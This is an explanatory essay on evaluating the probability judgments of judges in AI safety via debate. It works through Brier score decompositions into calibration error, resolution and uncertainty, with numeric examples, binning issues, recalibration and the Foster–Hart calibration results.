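# Calibration versus resolution in evaluating judge probability estimates

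## What a debate asks of its judge, and how a stated probability is scored

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for their supervisors to answer alone. Two AI systems argue over a claim, and a judge, usually a person, says how likely the claim is to be true. To tell whether the method works, an evaluator has to know what makes such a probability good.

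A judge is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the claims to which it gives 70% are true. Resolution is how much the frequency of true claims varies across the judge's different answers. It is high if nearly all the claims given 90% are true and nearly all the claims given 20% are false. A judge can be calibrated and have no resolution. For example, if fifty of a hundred claims are true and the judge gives 50% to every one, its calibration is perfect, but its answers don't help a reader tell the true claims from the false ones.

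Resolution does not depend on direction. A judge who assigns 10% to every true claim and 90% to every false one has the maximum possible resolution, because the probabilities separate the two groups perfectly, even though they are reversed. Discrimination is a related quality that does depend on direction, since it means giving higher probabilities to true claims than to false ones.

### From a question to a ruling

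*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, and training pushes both systems towards whatever wins. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation. One system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The traveller might well have favoured Bali, then Alaska, then Bali again, and felt sure each time. The scheme depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and his co-authors treat as an empirical question about each setting.

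For larger problems, a debater breaks a claim into subclaims, then breaks down one of those, and so on until the judge can settle what remains directly. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that writes a long, complicated change to a piece of software. A second system reviews the code and asserts that one function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The coder defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer picks one step, a call to an outside library, and disputes what that library does. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer answers that the live software uses a different version. A person can now decide the debate by checking the version number, without reading the rest of the code.

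The claim about the version number is a leaf claim, a subclaim that goes to the judge without being broken down further. The name comes from picturing the whole argument as a branching tree. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, uses the same picture. It places the questions for humans at the leaves and describes systematic human error as a weak point of the method.

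The judge's ruling then becomes the training reward. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model as judge. They sampled the judge eight times on each exchange and rewarded each side with its share of the votes. If six of the eight votes went to the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. If the votes always split four to four, each side would receive 0.5 whatever it argued, and the debaters would learn nothing from the ruling.

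In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) used human debaters and scored each one by the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. If the judge gave 70% to one answer and 30% to the other, the debaters scored about −0.51 and −1.74. At 50%, the honest and dishonest debaters both scored −1.

### Scoring one claim, then many

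To score a judge, an experimenter needs claims whose truth the experimenter knows and the judge does not. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), an essay that called for debate experiments with people in all the roles, advises starting with such claims. Each claim has an outcome of 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The base rate is the share of true claims in the set. A probability judgment is the number between 0 and 1 that the judge assigns to a claim.

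The usual score, the Brier score, comes from weather forecasting. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed averaging the squared difference between each forecast and its outcome. Suppose the judge in the software debate gives a probability of 0.8 to the claim that the live system runs a different version of the library. If the claim is true, the penalty is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it is false, the penalty is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. An answer of 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.25 either way. An average of 0 over all the claims is perfect, and 1 is the worst possible. Brier's original version added the penalties for rain and for no rain, which doubles every figure; the modern form counts only one.

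Kolassa explains in *The Brier score and its decomposition* that squaring the error gives a judge an incentive to report its actual belief. If a judge believes a claim has a 70% chance of being true, stating 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while stating 1 gives 0.30. If the penalty were the absolute error instead, the expected penalties would be 0.42 and 0.30, so the judge would do best by claiming to be certain.

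A Brier score means little until one knows what a judge with no insight would have scored on the same claims. Brier worked this out for ten rain forecasts. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who could not tell one occasion from another would have done best to say 30% every time. On the modern scale that gives three penalties of 0.49 and seven of 0.09, with a mean of 0.21. The actual forecaster scored 0.095. In general the best constant judge, one who gives the same probability to every claim, states the base rate and scores

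base rate × (1 − base rate).

This quantity is the uncertainty of the set, and the judge cannot change it. It is 0.25 when half the claims are true and 0.09 when nine in ten are. A score of 0.15 is therefore good on the first set, but on the second it is worse than the score of a judge who always says 0.9. The same problem arises when judges give only a verdict. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) has models label answers as correct or incorrect, and it avoids plain accuracy as a measure because that would reward judges who default to one verdict.

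Different kinds of judge can get the same Brier score, because the score equals calibration error minus resolution plus uncertainty. On a balanced set, a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. So does a judge who says only 0% or 100% and is right three times in four, because a quarter of the answers get a penalty of 1 and the rest get none. The second judge is badly overconfident but sorts the claims fairly well, and an observer who knew the track record could usefully read "100%" as 75%. Brier noted in 1950 that a good match between forecasts and frequencies is not enough to show how useful the forecasts are. One must also know how often the forecaster uses each answer, and answers near 0% and 100% are generally the most useful.

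Michael and colleagues asked their judges for a probability before the arguments began. The questions were about short stories the judges had not read, and each offered one right and one wrong answer. In 91% of the debates, the opening probability was between 45% and 55%, which was correct for a judge who knew nothing about the story. A judge who kept that estimate would have scored close to 0.25 with hardly any calibration error.

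### Two quantities that go by the name of confidence

Studies of debate use "confidence" for two different numbers. One is the probability that a claim is true. Michael and colleagues collected this kind by asking judges for a probability on each answer, such as 70% on A and 30% on B. The other is the probability that the judge's own chosen answer is right. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) had judges call a claim about COVID-19 true or false and then rate their confidence from 0 to 100. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) likewise had judges pick one of two statements and then rate their confidence.

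If a judge always picks the likelier side, its confidence in its answer is the larger of p and 1 − p, where p is the probability it assigns to the claim being true. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), a study of AI safety judges, defines confidence this way. A judge at 20% and a judge at 80% are both 80% confident, the first that the claim is false and the second that it is true, so recovering p from a confidence rating also requires knowing the verdict.

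Converting the probability that a claim is true into confidence in the verdict does not change the Brier score. A judge who gives a false claim a 20% probability scores (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04. If the same judge instead reports 80% confidence in the correct verdict of "false", the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. The no-skill benchmark does change, because the event is now "the judge is right", and its frequency is the judge's accuracy. By Brier's reasoning, the best constant confidence equals that accuracy and scores accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

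For example, a judge might assess 100 claims, half of them true. The judge gives 50 claims an 80% probability of being true, and 40 of those are true. The judge gives the other 50 a 20% probability, and 10 of those are true.

| | As claim probabilities | As confidence in own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The claim is true | The verdict is right |
| Stated numbers | 80% on fifty claims, 20% on fifty | 80% on all hundred |
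| Frequency of the event | 50% | 80% |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| No-skill benchmark | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 |

These answers beat the benchmark by 0.09 when scored as probabilities that the claim is true, and all of that gain is resolution. The same answers have no resolution when scored as confidence ratings, because the judge is equally confident in every verdict. Both readings are correct, since the judge can tell true claims from false ones but can't tell which of its verdicts are more likely to be wrong.

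The choice of benchmark changes how one reads published results. After debates, the judges in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues were right 70.1% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.231, slightly better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. But Rahman and colleagues plotted accuracy against confidence, so the event is a right answer and the benchmark is 0.701 × 0.299, or about 0.21. The judges would have scored better by stating 70% confidence every time. The comparison group, who heard a single adviser argue for an assigned side, were right 60.0% of the time and scored 0.335 against a benchmark of 0.24. Debate thus improved the Brier score by about 0.10, and the difference in accuracy accounts for only about 0.03 of that. The rest comes from the confidence ratings, and Rahman and colleagues describe it as better calibration, though a change in resolution could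 have contributed. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) likewise uses the Brier score itself as the measure of calibration.

The rating scale may cause some of the trouble. On a true-or-false question, nobody should be less than 50% sure of an answer they chose freely, since the other answer would then be the better choice. Yet when Rahman and colleagues sorted judges by initial confidence, they had enough ratings of 0 to 40 to form a separate group. Carro and colleagues labelled the bottom of their scale "not at all confident". A judge who takes that label to mean a pure guess, and answers 0, will be right about half the time and incur a mean penalty of 0.5, twice the penalty for answering 50%. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs*, ratings for the chosen answer ran from 55% to 95%, which rules out this misunderstanding.

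### Why the question has become practical

UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* includes good human input among its conditions for success. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, argues that human judgments enter every stage of alignment training and that researchers have examined their properties remarkably little. Research on forecasting gives some ground for optimism. The 2019 essay points to the Good Judgment Project, in which some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals, and brief training in probability still improved forecasts a year or two later. The essay proposed looking for "superjudges" of debates in the same way.

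UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* agenda proposes specific research on this. One proposal is to run prover-estimator debate, a protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, with human participants. One debater breaks a claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, assigns probabilities to them. Another proposal is to test whether training improves when developers weight human ratings by the raters' confidence. The Institute suggests giving less weight either to a rater's hesitant choices or to raters who are less calibrated.

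There is evidence that such weighting can help. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, pooling several human judges and weighting their votes by confidence raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Unweighted majorities were also more accurate than single judges, so part of the gain came from having more votes. In non-interactive debates, discarding every judgment with a confidence below 75% left 65% of the questions, and the judges were right on 94% of those. Among the panel methods Carro and colleagues tried with people, weighted voting did best, with accuracy rising from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

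Weighting each rater's judgments by confidence can work only if the confidence ratings have resolution, meaning that the rater is right more often when more confident. It would do nothing for the judge in the table, who is 80% confident every time. Weighting between raters by calibration alone would, on a balanced set of claims, give full weight to the judge who always says 50% and less to the overconfident judge who is right three times in four.

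## How the Brier score divides into calibration, resolution and uncertainty

Judges with quite different faults can get the same Brier score. Telling them apart requires separating the effect of the numbers they assign from the effect of how they sort the claims. The meteorologist Sanders was apparently the first to do this, in 1963, according to *External Correspondence* (Yates, 1982), a psychologist's review of such methods. Another meteorologist, Murphy, arrived at the three terms now in general use in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973).

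Suppose a judge assesses 100 claims, 50 of them true. It assigns a 90% probability of being true to 50 of the claims, and 40 of those are true. It assigns 10% to the other 50, and 10 of those are true.

### Grouping the claims by answer

Each group contains all the claims with the same stated probability, p. The share of true claims in the group is f, and the outcome of a single claim is y, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. In the example, p is 0.9 and f is 0.8 in the first group, and p is 0.1 and f is 0.2 in the second.

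The error on any one claim is p − y = (p − f) + (f − y). Squaring it gives

(p − y)² = (p − f)² + (f − y)² + 2(p − f)(f − y).

Now average over the group. The last term vanishes, because p − f is the same for every claim in the group and f − y averages to zero, f being the average of y. The middle term averages to f(1 − f), since a share f of the claims miss by 1 − f and the rest miss by f. That leaves

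mean penalty in the group = (p − f)² + f(1 − f).

In the first group, forty true claims get a penalty of 0.01 each and ten false ones get 0.81 each, for a mean of 0.17. The formula gives the same result, 0.01 + 0.16 = 0.17. The second group works the same way, with true and false swapped.

Averaging over the groups, with each group weighted by its size, gives Sanders's result. The average of (p − f)² is the calibration error. The average of f(1 − f) is the penalty that would remain if the judge had stated each group's true frequency. This second term contains no stated probability, but the judge still affects it because, as Yates points out, the judge's answers determine which claims are grouped together. The term is zero only if the claims in each group are either all true or all false.

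The second step brings in the base rate, b. The average of f over the groups is b, so the average of f(1 − f) equals b minus the average of f². Resolution is the average of (f − b)², which works out to the average of f² minus b². Substituting one into the other gives

average of f(1 − f) = b(1 − b) − resolution.

In the example, both groups lie 0.3 away from the base rate, so resolution is 0.09, and 0.16 = 0.25 − 0.09. Putting the two steps together gives the full identity:

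Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

0.17 = 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.25

*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (Vieira, 2026) derives the second step in one line from the law of total variance, which splits the variance of any quantity into a part between groups and a part within them. Uncertainty is the total variance of the outcomes, and resolution is the part between groups, so resolution can never exceed uncertainty. This judge's answers account for 0.09 of the total variance of 0.25, or 36%.

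These names can mislead readers of the older literature. Sanders used "resolution" for the average of f(1 − f), where lower is better, while Murphy's resolution is better when higher. Murphy also called the calibration error "reliability", so a perfectly calibrated judge has a reliability of zero. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, suggest "miscalibration" as a better name. They also add up the penalties for every possible answer to a question, as Brier did, so their calibration error can be as high as 2.

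### The same terms as differences between three scores

Murphy's own derivation was long and relied on geometry and repeated solving of quadratic equations, according to Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*. Siegert's replacement needs only three Brier scores. One is the score of the answers as the judge issued them. Another is the score after recalibration, which here means replacing each answer by the frequency of true claims in its group. The third is the score of a constant judge who states the base rate. Adding and subtracting the same quantities gives

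issued = (issued − recalibrated) − (base-rate − recalibrated) + base-rate.

The first bracket is the calibration error, the second is the resolution, and the last term is the uncertainty. The proof starts from the score for one group, which is (p − f)² + f(1 − f) for stating p, f(1 − f) for stating f, and (b − f)² + f(1 − f) for stating b. Subtracting the second score from the other two leaves (p − f)² and (b − f)². For the judge in the example, the three scores are 0.17, 0.16 and 0.25, so the calibration error is 0.01 and the resolution is 0.09.

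In this version, calibration error is how much the judge's Brier score would have improved if it had restated its answers with hindsight, and resolution is how much better those restated answers would have scored than the base rate. The next section covers whether the same restatement would help on new claims.

Siegert notes that the equation holds for any score, since it only adds and subtracts. The Brier score is special because the differences are squared distances on a reliability diagram, which plots observed frequency against stated probability. Calibration error measures how far the points lie from the diagonal, where the two are equal. Resolution measures how far they lie from a horizontal line at the base rate. The judge's first group is 0.1 below the diagonal and 0.3 above the horizontal line.

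### Five judges on the same hundred claims

The next table compares this judge with four others on the same claims. Four of the five sort the claims into the same two groups of 50, one 80% true and the other 20% true, and differ only in the probabilities they assign to each group. The fifth assigns the same probability to every claim. Uncertainty is 0.25 for all five.

| Answers to the two groups | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
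|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.65 |

The four sorting judges have the same resolution because its formula contains only the frequencies in the groups. Yates remarks that one could compute resolution even if the answers were not numbers. A judge who wrote "red" on the first fifty claims and "blue" on the rest would also have a resolution of 0.09.

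This is also why resolution ignores direction. The answers in the last row are reversed, which raises the calibration error but doesn't lower the resolution. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) gives a calibration error of 1, the worst possible value, for a classifier that assigns 0 to everything true and 1 to everything false.

Yates thought that a reversed forecaster could be very useful. Suppose that when Market Analyst A says there is a 20% chance of a stock rising, it rises 20% of the time, and when A says 70%, it rises 70% of the time. When Analyst B says 20%, the stock always rises, and when B says 70%, it never does. An investor who knows both records should prefer B and do the opposite of what B's forecasts suggest. Yet if both analysts use their two answers equally often, A's Brier score is 0.185 and B's is 0.565, which is much worse because lower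 scores are better. In debate training, the judge's ruling is itself the reward, so a reversed judge would reward the wrong debater until somebody checked its answers against known outcomes.

A different division of the Brier score does reflect direction. Yates writes the score as the uncertainty, plus the variance of the judge's answers, plus the squared gap between the average answer and the base rate, minus twice the covariance of answers and outcomes. The covariance is 0.12 for the judge who says 0.9 and 0.1, and −0.12 for the reversed judge, who says 0.1 and 0.9. Unlike resolution, it also depends on how far apart the judge's answers are. It is 0.09 for the calibrated judge and 0.03 for the cautious one who says 0.6 and 0.4, although both sort the claims equally well. The correlation between answers and outcomes does not depend on this spread. It is 0.6 for all three judges who have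 the direction right and −0.6 for the reversed one. Vieira rearranges the formula so that one term is a penalty for imperfect correlation. This penalty is 0.16 for the judge who says 0.9 and 0.1 and 0.64 for the reversed judge, which accounts for the whole difference between their scores.

### Different faults behind the same score

The judge who says 0.6 and 0.4 is underconfident and scores 0.20. If the same judge said 1 and 0 instead, it would be overconfident but would still score 0.20, because both sets of answers miss the true frequencies of 0.8 and 0.2 by the same amount. Another judge might sort the claims less well, into a group with 36 true claims out of 50 and a group with 14 out of 50, and state probabilities of 0.72 and 0.28. That judge is well calibrated but has lower resolution, and its score also rounds to 0.20.

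Murphy's terms separate the third judge, which has a calibration error of zero and a resolution of about 0.05, from the timid and overconfident judges, which both have a calibration error of 0.04 and a resolution of 0.09. Because the terms are the same for those two, one has to look at the groups themselves or at the reliability diagram to tell them apart.

Merkle and Hartman observe that if two forecasters have the same Brier score, neither can be better than the other on both calibration and resolution. This holds on a shared set of claims because equal scores mean that the difference between calibration error and resolution is the same for both forecasters. They take this as a sign of how hard it is to do well on both, but it only constrains judges whose scores are equal. In the table, the judge that gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has a lower calibration error than the one that gives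 0.6 and 0.4, and its resolution is no lower.

A poor Brier score can hide some ability to tell cases apart. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells were cancerous, knowing that half of them would be. One group began with a calibration error of 0.063 and a resolution of 0.058. By Murphy's identity, that implies a Brier score of about 0.255, slightly worse than always answering 50%. These people could tell the cells apart to some extent, putting about 70% of them on the correct side of 50%, but their extreme answers cancelled out the benefit.

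That group then practised with an AI system that displayed cautious probabilities. In a test afterwards without the AI, their calibration error was 0.041 and their resolution had risen by 0.010. These figures imply a Brier score of about 0.22, with roughly two thirds of the improvement coming from calibration. The rise in resolution was not reliably larger than in two comparison groups, who saw more confident probabilities or plain verdicts from the same system. The practice had mostly taught people to use less extreme numbers, but someone who saw only the Brier scores might have concluded that it had taught them to recognise cancer cells.

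Because resolution is a summary, judges with nearly the same resolution can be useful for different things. Suppose one judge picks out 26 claims, all of them true, and cannot distinguish among the other 74, of which 24 are true. This judge's resolution is 0.088, almost the same as that of the judges who sort the claims into groups that are 80% and 20% true. A person who acts only when at least 95% sure could act on the first judge's 26 claims but never on the other judges' answers. A person content with 75% would get 50 usable claims from the second kind of judge and only 26 from the first. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* makes the general point that equal resolution can support opposite decisions at different thresholds.

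### When the base rate is not one half

The constant 50% judge is calibrated only because half the claims are true. If 70 of the 100 claims were true, its score would still be 0.25, but the uncertainty would fall to 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 and the calibration error would be (0.5 − 0.7)² = 0.04. The calibrated constant answer would then be 70%, which scores 0.21 but still does not distinguish true claims from false ones. Yates shows that, in general, a constant answer c scores b(1 − b) + (c − b)², where b is the base rate. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) notes that the base rate is always a calibrated forecast, though few people would call it informative.

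An answer of 50% is therefore not a neutral way to express ignorance. Yates asked 38 students and staff at two Michigan universities to forecast twenty basketball games, of which the home team won 65%. Answering 65% every time would have scored 0.2275, and only nine people did better. Fifteen did worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time. One participant answered 50% for every game and another answered 60%, so their calibration errors were 0.0225 and 0.0025, and both had zero resolution. The rest tended to move towards 50% on games they felt they knew little about. But their ratings of their own knowledge had almost no correlation with how well they forecast, so an answer near 50% was a poor sign that a forecast deserved less trust.

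Differences in base rate can reverse the ranking of two judges. In another of Yates's examples, a diagnostician scores 0.13 when 10% of the patients are ill, which is 0.04 worse than always answering 10%. A second diagnostician scores 0.23 when 45% are ill, which is about 0.02 better than always answering 45%.

The base rate can even depend on how the experimenter words the claims. Suppose the constant 70% judge is scored on the set where 70 of the 100 claims are true, but the experimenter replaces 50 of the claims, 35 of them true, with their negations. A consistent judge now gives 30% for those 50. Every penalty is the same as before, so the score is still 0.21. But 50 of the 100 claims are now true, so uncertainty rises from 0.21 to 0.25 and resolution rises from 0 to 0.04, even though the judge's only information is still that the original wordings tend to be true.

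Merkle and Hartman encountered this problem in a forecasting tournament whose questions ranged from wars to stock indices. Which outcome counted as "alternative A" was arbitrary, and the choice changed both calibration and resolution. They address this by computing the terms under many labellings and averaging them. Researchers running a debate study with two answers per question must also choose how to label the answers. They should set the rule before computing anything and use it for every judge they compare.

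### When different answers share a bin

The derivation assumed that every claim in a group has the same stated probability. If a judge never repeats an answer, each group contains a single claim, so the group's frequency is 0 or 1. The split then becomes meaningless, as Prati and Johari point out, because the calibration error equals the whole Brier score and the resolution equals the uncertainty, however good or bad the judge is. Analysts therefore usually put nearby answers into bins, such as 60% to 80%, and use the average answer in each bin as p.

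With bins, the three terms no longer add up to the score. In 2008 Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, worked out what is missing. The complete formula is

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty + within-bin variance − 2 × within-bin covariance.

The variance measures how much the judge's answers differ inside each bin. The covariance measures whether higher answers inside a bin go with true claims. Both are averages over all the bins, and both are zero if each bin contains only one distinct answer.

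The effect is extreme when all the answers of the judge who says 0.8 and 0.2 go into a single bin. The average answer is 0.5 and half the claims are true, so calibration error and resolution are both zero and the three terms add up to 0.25. This overstates the actual score, which is 0.16. Adding the within-bin variance (0.09) and subtracting twice the covariance (also 0.09) gives the correct value, since 0.25 + 0.09 − 0.18 = 0.16. For the reversed judge, the three terms again add up to 0.25, which understates the actual score of 0.65.

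The discrepancy can be large in real data. Stephenson and colleagues examined 4,928 sea temperature forecasts with a Brier score of 0.19. With few bins, the three terms combined exceeded the score by up to 25%. The extra terms were still substantial with five bins.

Researchers disagree about where the extra terms belong. Stephenson and colleagues add them to resolution, reasoning that a one-to-one relabelling of the answers cannot easily remove them. Siegert uses score differences, which include them in the calibration error. Prati and Johari leave them out and treat the three-term split as exact for a hypothetical judge who had announced the bin averages. A study that reports only "calibration error" and "resolution" should therefore state which convention and how many bins it used.

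One can also fit a smooth or stepped curve of frequency against stated probability, instead of using bins, and recalibrate with it in Siegert's formula. The result depends on the curve chosen. For 27 yearly forecasts of whether the European summer would be warmer than the year before, Siegert found a calibration error of 0.022 and a resolution of 0.125 when recalibrating with five bins. A logistic curve, which has only two adjustable parameters, gave 0.010 and 0.113. With so few forecasts, the bins can fit chance patterns, a bias covered in the later section on estimation.

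*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) uses isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the stated probability rises. The terms then add up exactly and are never negative. But this method changes what resolution means. For the reversed judge in the table, the frequency of true claims drops from 80% to 20% as the stated probability rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The best curve that never falls is a flat line at 50%, so the resolution is zero and the calibration error is 0.40. Under Murphy's formula, the same judge has a resolution of 0.09 and a calibration error of 0.49. With isotonic regression, a judge gets no credit for sorting claims the wrong way round, which suits an evaluator who doesn't plan to reverse the judge's answers.

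### Other scores divide in the same way

A score is proper if a judge can expect to do best by stating its actual belief, and strictly proper if every other answer is expected to do worse. Bröcker proves that every strictly proper score divides into calibration error, resolution and uncertainty, including for questions with more than two possible outcomes. The general formula replaces the squared distance (p − f)² with the expected extra penalty for stating p instead of f when the true frequency is f. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (Pohle, 2020) extends the result to forecasts of averages and other quantities, and interprets calibration error as systematic mistakes and resolution as information content.

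One example is the base-2 logarithmic score with its sign reversed to make it a penalty. Michael and colleagues used the unreversed score to reward their debaters. On the hundred claims, the uncertainty is 1 and the four sorting judges all have a resolution of 0.28. The calibration errors are 0 for answers of 0.8 and 0.2, 0.06 for 0.9 and 0.1, 0.13 for 0.6 and 0.4, and 1.97 for the reversed judge. The Brier score ranks these four judges in the same order. But a judge who says 1 and 0 has an infinite logarithmic penalty, because it gave zero probability to twenty outcomes that occurred, whereas under the Brier score it ties with the judge who says 0.6 and 0.4. Yates prefers the Brier score because one such mistake makes the logarithmic score infinite whatever happens on the other occasions.

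*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) divides the score further by comparing what the judge's answer conveys with what the available evidence would have allowed. The calibrated judge who says 0.8 and 0.2 has a penalty of 0.16, which cannot be reduced by replacing those two numbers with others. If an ideal reader of the same debates could sort the claims into groups that were 90% and 10% true, that reader would score 0.09. In that case, 0.07 of the judge's penalty comes from information it failed to extract, and the remaining 0.09 comes from doubt that the debates left open. Murphy's three terms are the same however the 0.16 divides. Low resolution may therefore mean a weak judge or uninformative arguments, and to find out which, an evaluator needs to have a stronger judge read the same transcripts.

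## What recalibration can repair and what it cannot

Anyone with a record of a judge's past answers and their outcomes can try to recalibrate the judge, which *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) describes as a common suggestion for poorly calibrated forecasters. Recalibration cannot raise resolution, which is the main reason to care more about resolution than calibration. But this reasoning assumes that new claims will resemble those in the record.

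### Calibration without knowledge

A judge who always states the base rate is calibrated without assessing any claims, but still has to know the base rate. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who doesn't know the base rate can still bring the stated probabilities as close as desired to the observed frequencies, on any sequence of events, by choosing answers partly at random.

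Randomness matters because an opponent who knows the forecaster's exact rule can work out the next answer from the record so far. The opponent can then make the next event happen whenever the answer will be below 50%, and prevent it otherwise. Every answer misses its observed frequency by at least 0.5, so the calibration error is at least 0.25. If the forecaster draws the answer at random, an opponent who has to act before the draw knows only the probability of each possible answer.

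Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, outline a short proof from game theory. They treat forecasting as a zero-sum game in which Nature picks the events and the forecaster wants a low calibration error. If Nature has to announce its strategy first, including any odds it uses, the forecaster can work out the probability of each next event and state it, rounded to the nearest permitted answer. Over a long sequence, the frequencies will be close to the answers. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to every strategy, so by the minimax theorem one randomised strategy does well against all of them, even if Nature announces nothing. Hart (2021), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, shows that N³ events are enough to guarantee an error of at most 1/N, measured as the average absolute gap between answer and frequency. For an error of at most 0.1, 1,000 events are enough.

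This proof doesn't provide the strategy itself. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (Foster, 1999) gives one that randomises only between two neighbouring answers, so chance affects just the last digit. *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives a simpler version. For each permitted answer, the forecaster keeps a running gap: the number of true claims that received the answer minus the number there should have been. If an answer's gap is zero, the forecaster gives that answer. Otherwise there must be two neighbouring answers where the lower has had too many true claims and the higher too few, because 0% can only have too many and 100% too few. The forecaster picks between these two at random, choosing each with probability inversely proportional to the size of its gap.

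For example, suppose a forecaster has said 60% twenty times, and 14 of those claims were true instead of 12, a gap of +2. It has also said 70% twenty times, and 11 were true instead of 14, a gap of −3. For the next claim, it chooses at random, saying 60% with probability 0.6 and 70% with probability 0.4. If the claim is true, either the gap at 60% grows to +2.4 or the gap at 70% shrinks to −2.7. If it is false, either the gap at 60% shrinks to +1.4 or the gap at 70% grows to −3.7. With these odds, the expected harm and benefit almost cancel. To a first approximation, the sum of the squared gaps rises by an average of 0.24 whether the claim is true or false. If the two answers were one percentage point apart instead of ten, with the same gaps, the rise would be 0.024.

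The method ignores the content of the claim, and Foster and Hart call it "backcasting" because it only corrects errors in the past record. On a long series of claims as unpredictable as coin tosses, its answers would settle near 50% and have almost no resolution.

Stricter checks can catch some ignorant forecasters. Foster and Vohra's survey includes an example in which events follow the pattern no, no, yes, yes. A constant forecast of 50% is calibrated on the whole sequence, on the odd-numbered events and on the even-numbered ones, but it fails on the events that follow two noes, which are always yes. However, Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved that, for any countable list of such checks, some forecasting scheme passes them all on every sequence. Sandroni also proved, more generally, that a forecaster who knows nothing can reliably pass any test that decides after a finite number of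 events and reliably passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) conclude that evaluators should test expertise with the Brier score, not with calibration alone.

### Why relabelling cannot add resolution

*Calibeating* includes an example in which it rains on every odd day and never on even days. If a forecaster says 75% on odd days and 25% on even days, recalibration improves the Brier score from 0.0625 to 0. A forecaster who always says 50% stays at 0.25, because recalibration can only replace every 50% with the same number.

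Resolution can fall if a correction gives two different answers the same label. Suppose a calibrated judge answers 100%, 60%, 40% and 0%, each for 25 claims. Its resolution is 0.13. If an experimenter records only whether each answer was above or below 50%, there are 50 verdicts of "true" and 50 of "false", 40 of each are right, and resolution falls to 0.09.

The statisticians DeGroot and Fienberg described the general relation in 1982. One judge's answers are sufficient for another's if a person who sees only the first judge's answers could imitate the second judge, using random draws where necessary, so that the imitations match the truth just as often as the originals do. The four-answer judge is sufficient for its own verdicts. Those verdicts are in turn sufficient for a noisier judge who reverses a quarter of them at random, leaving groups that are 65% and 35% true and a resolution of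 0.0225. Nobody can recover the original answers from the noisy ones. When both judges are calibrated, DeGroot and Fienberg call the sufficient judge "at least as refined" as the other.

Bröcker proves that a judge whose answers are sufficient for another's has at least as much resolution. For the Brier score, the result is

resolution of the second judge = resolution of the first − average of (f₁ − f₂)²,

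where f₁ and f₂ are the frequencies of true claims in the groups to which the two judges assign a claim. Sufficiency means that f₂ is the average of f₁ within each of the second judge's groups. The variance of f₁ therefore splits into a part between those groups, which is the second judge's resolution, and a part within them, which cannot be negative. When the four-answer judge's verdict is "true", f₂ is 0.8 and f₁ is either 1 or 0.6. The difference is 0.2 each time, and the same holds for "false", so the verdicts lose 0.04 of resolution. Any correction that uses only the judge's answer is a case of this rule, so it cannot raise resolution. Bröcker proves the result for all strictly proper scores.

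Many pairs of judges have no such ordering. The previous section compared a judge who picks out 26 certainly true claims with judges who sort the claims into groups that are 80% and 20% true. Neither can imitate the other, since the sorting judges have no group that is entirely true and the first judge has no group less than 32% true. Bröcker thinks it plausible that the ranking of such judges depends on the score, and it does for these judges. The sorting judges have slightly more resolution under the Brier score (0.090 against 0.088) but less under the logarithmic score (0.28 against 0.33). If the judges are uncalibrated, even a sufficient judge can have the worse total score, because its calibration error may outweigh its extra resolution.

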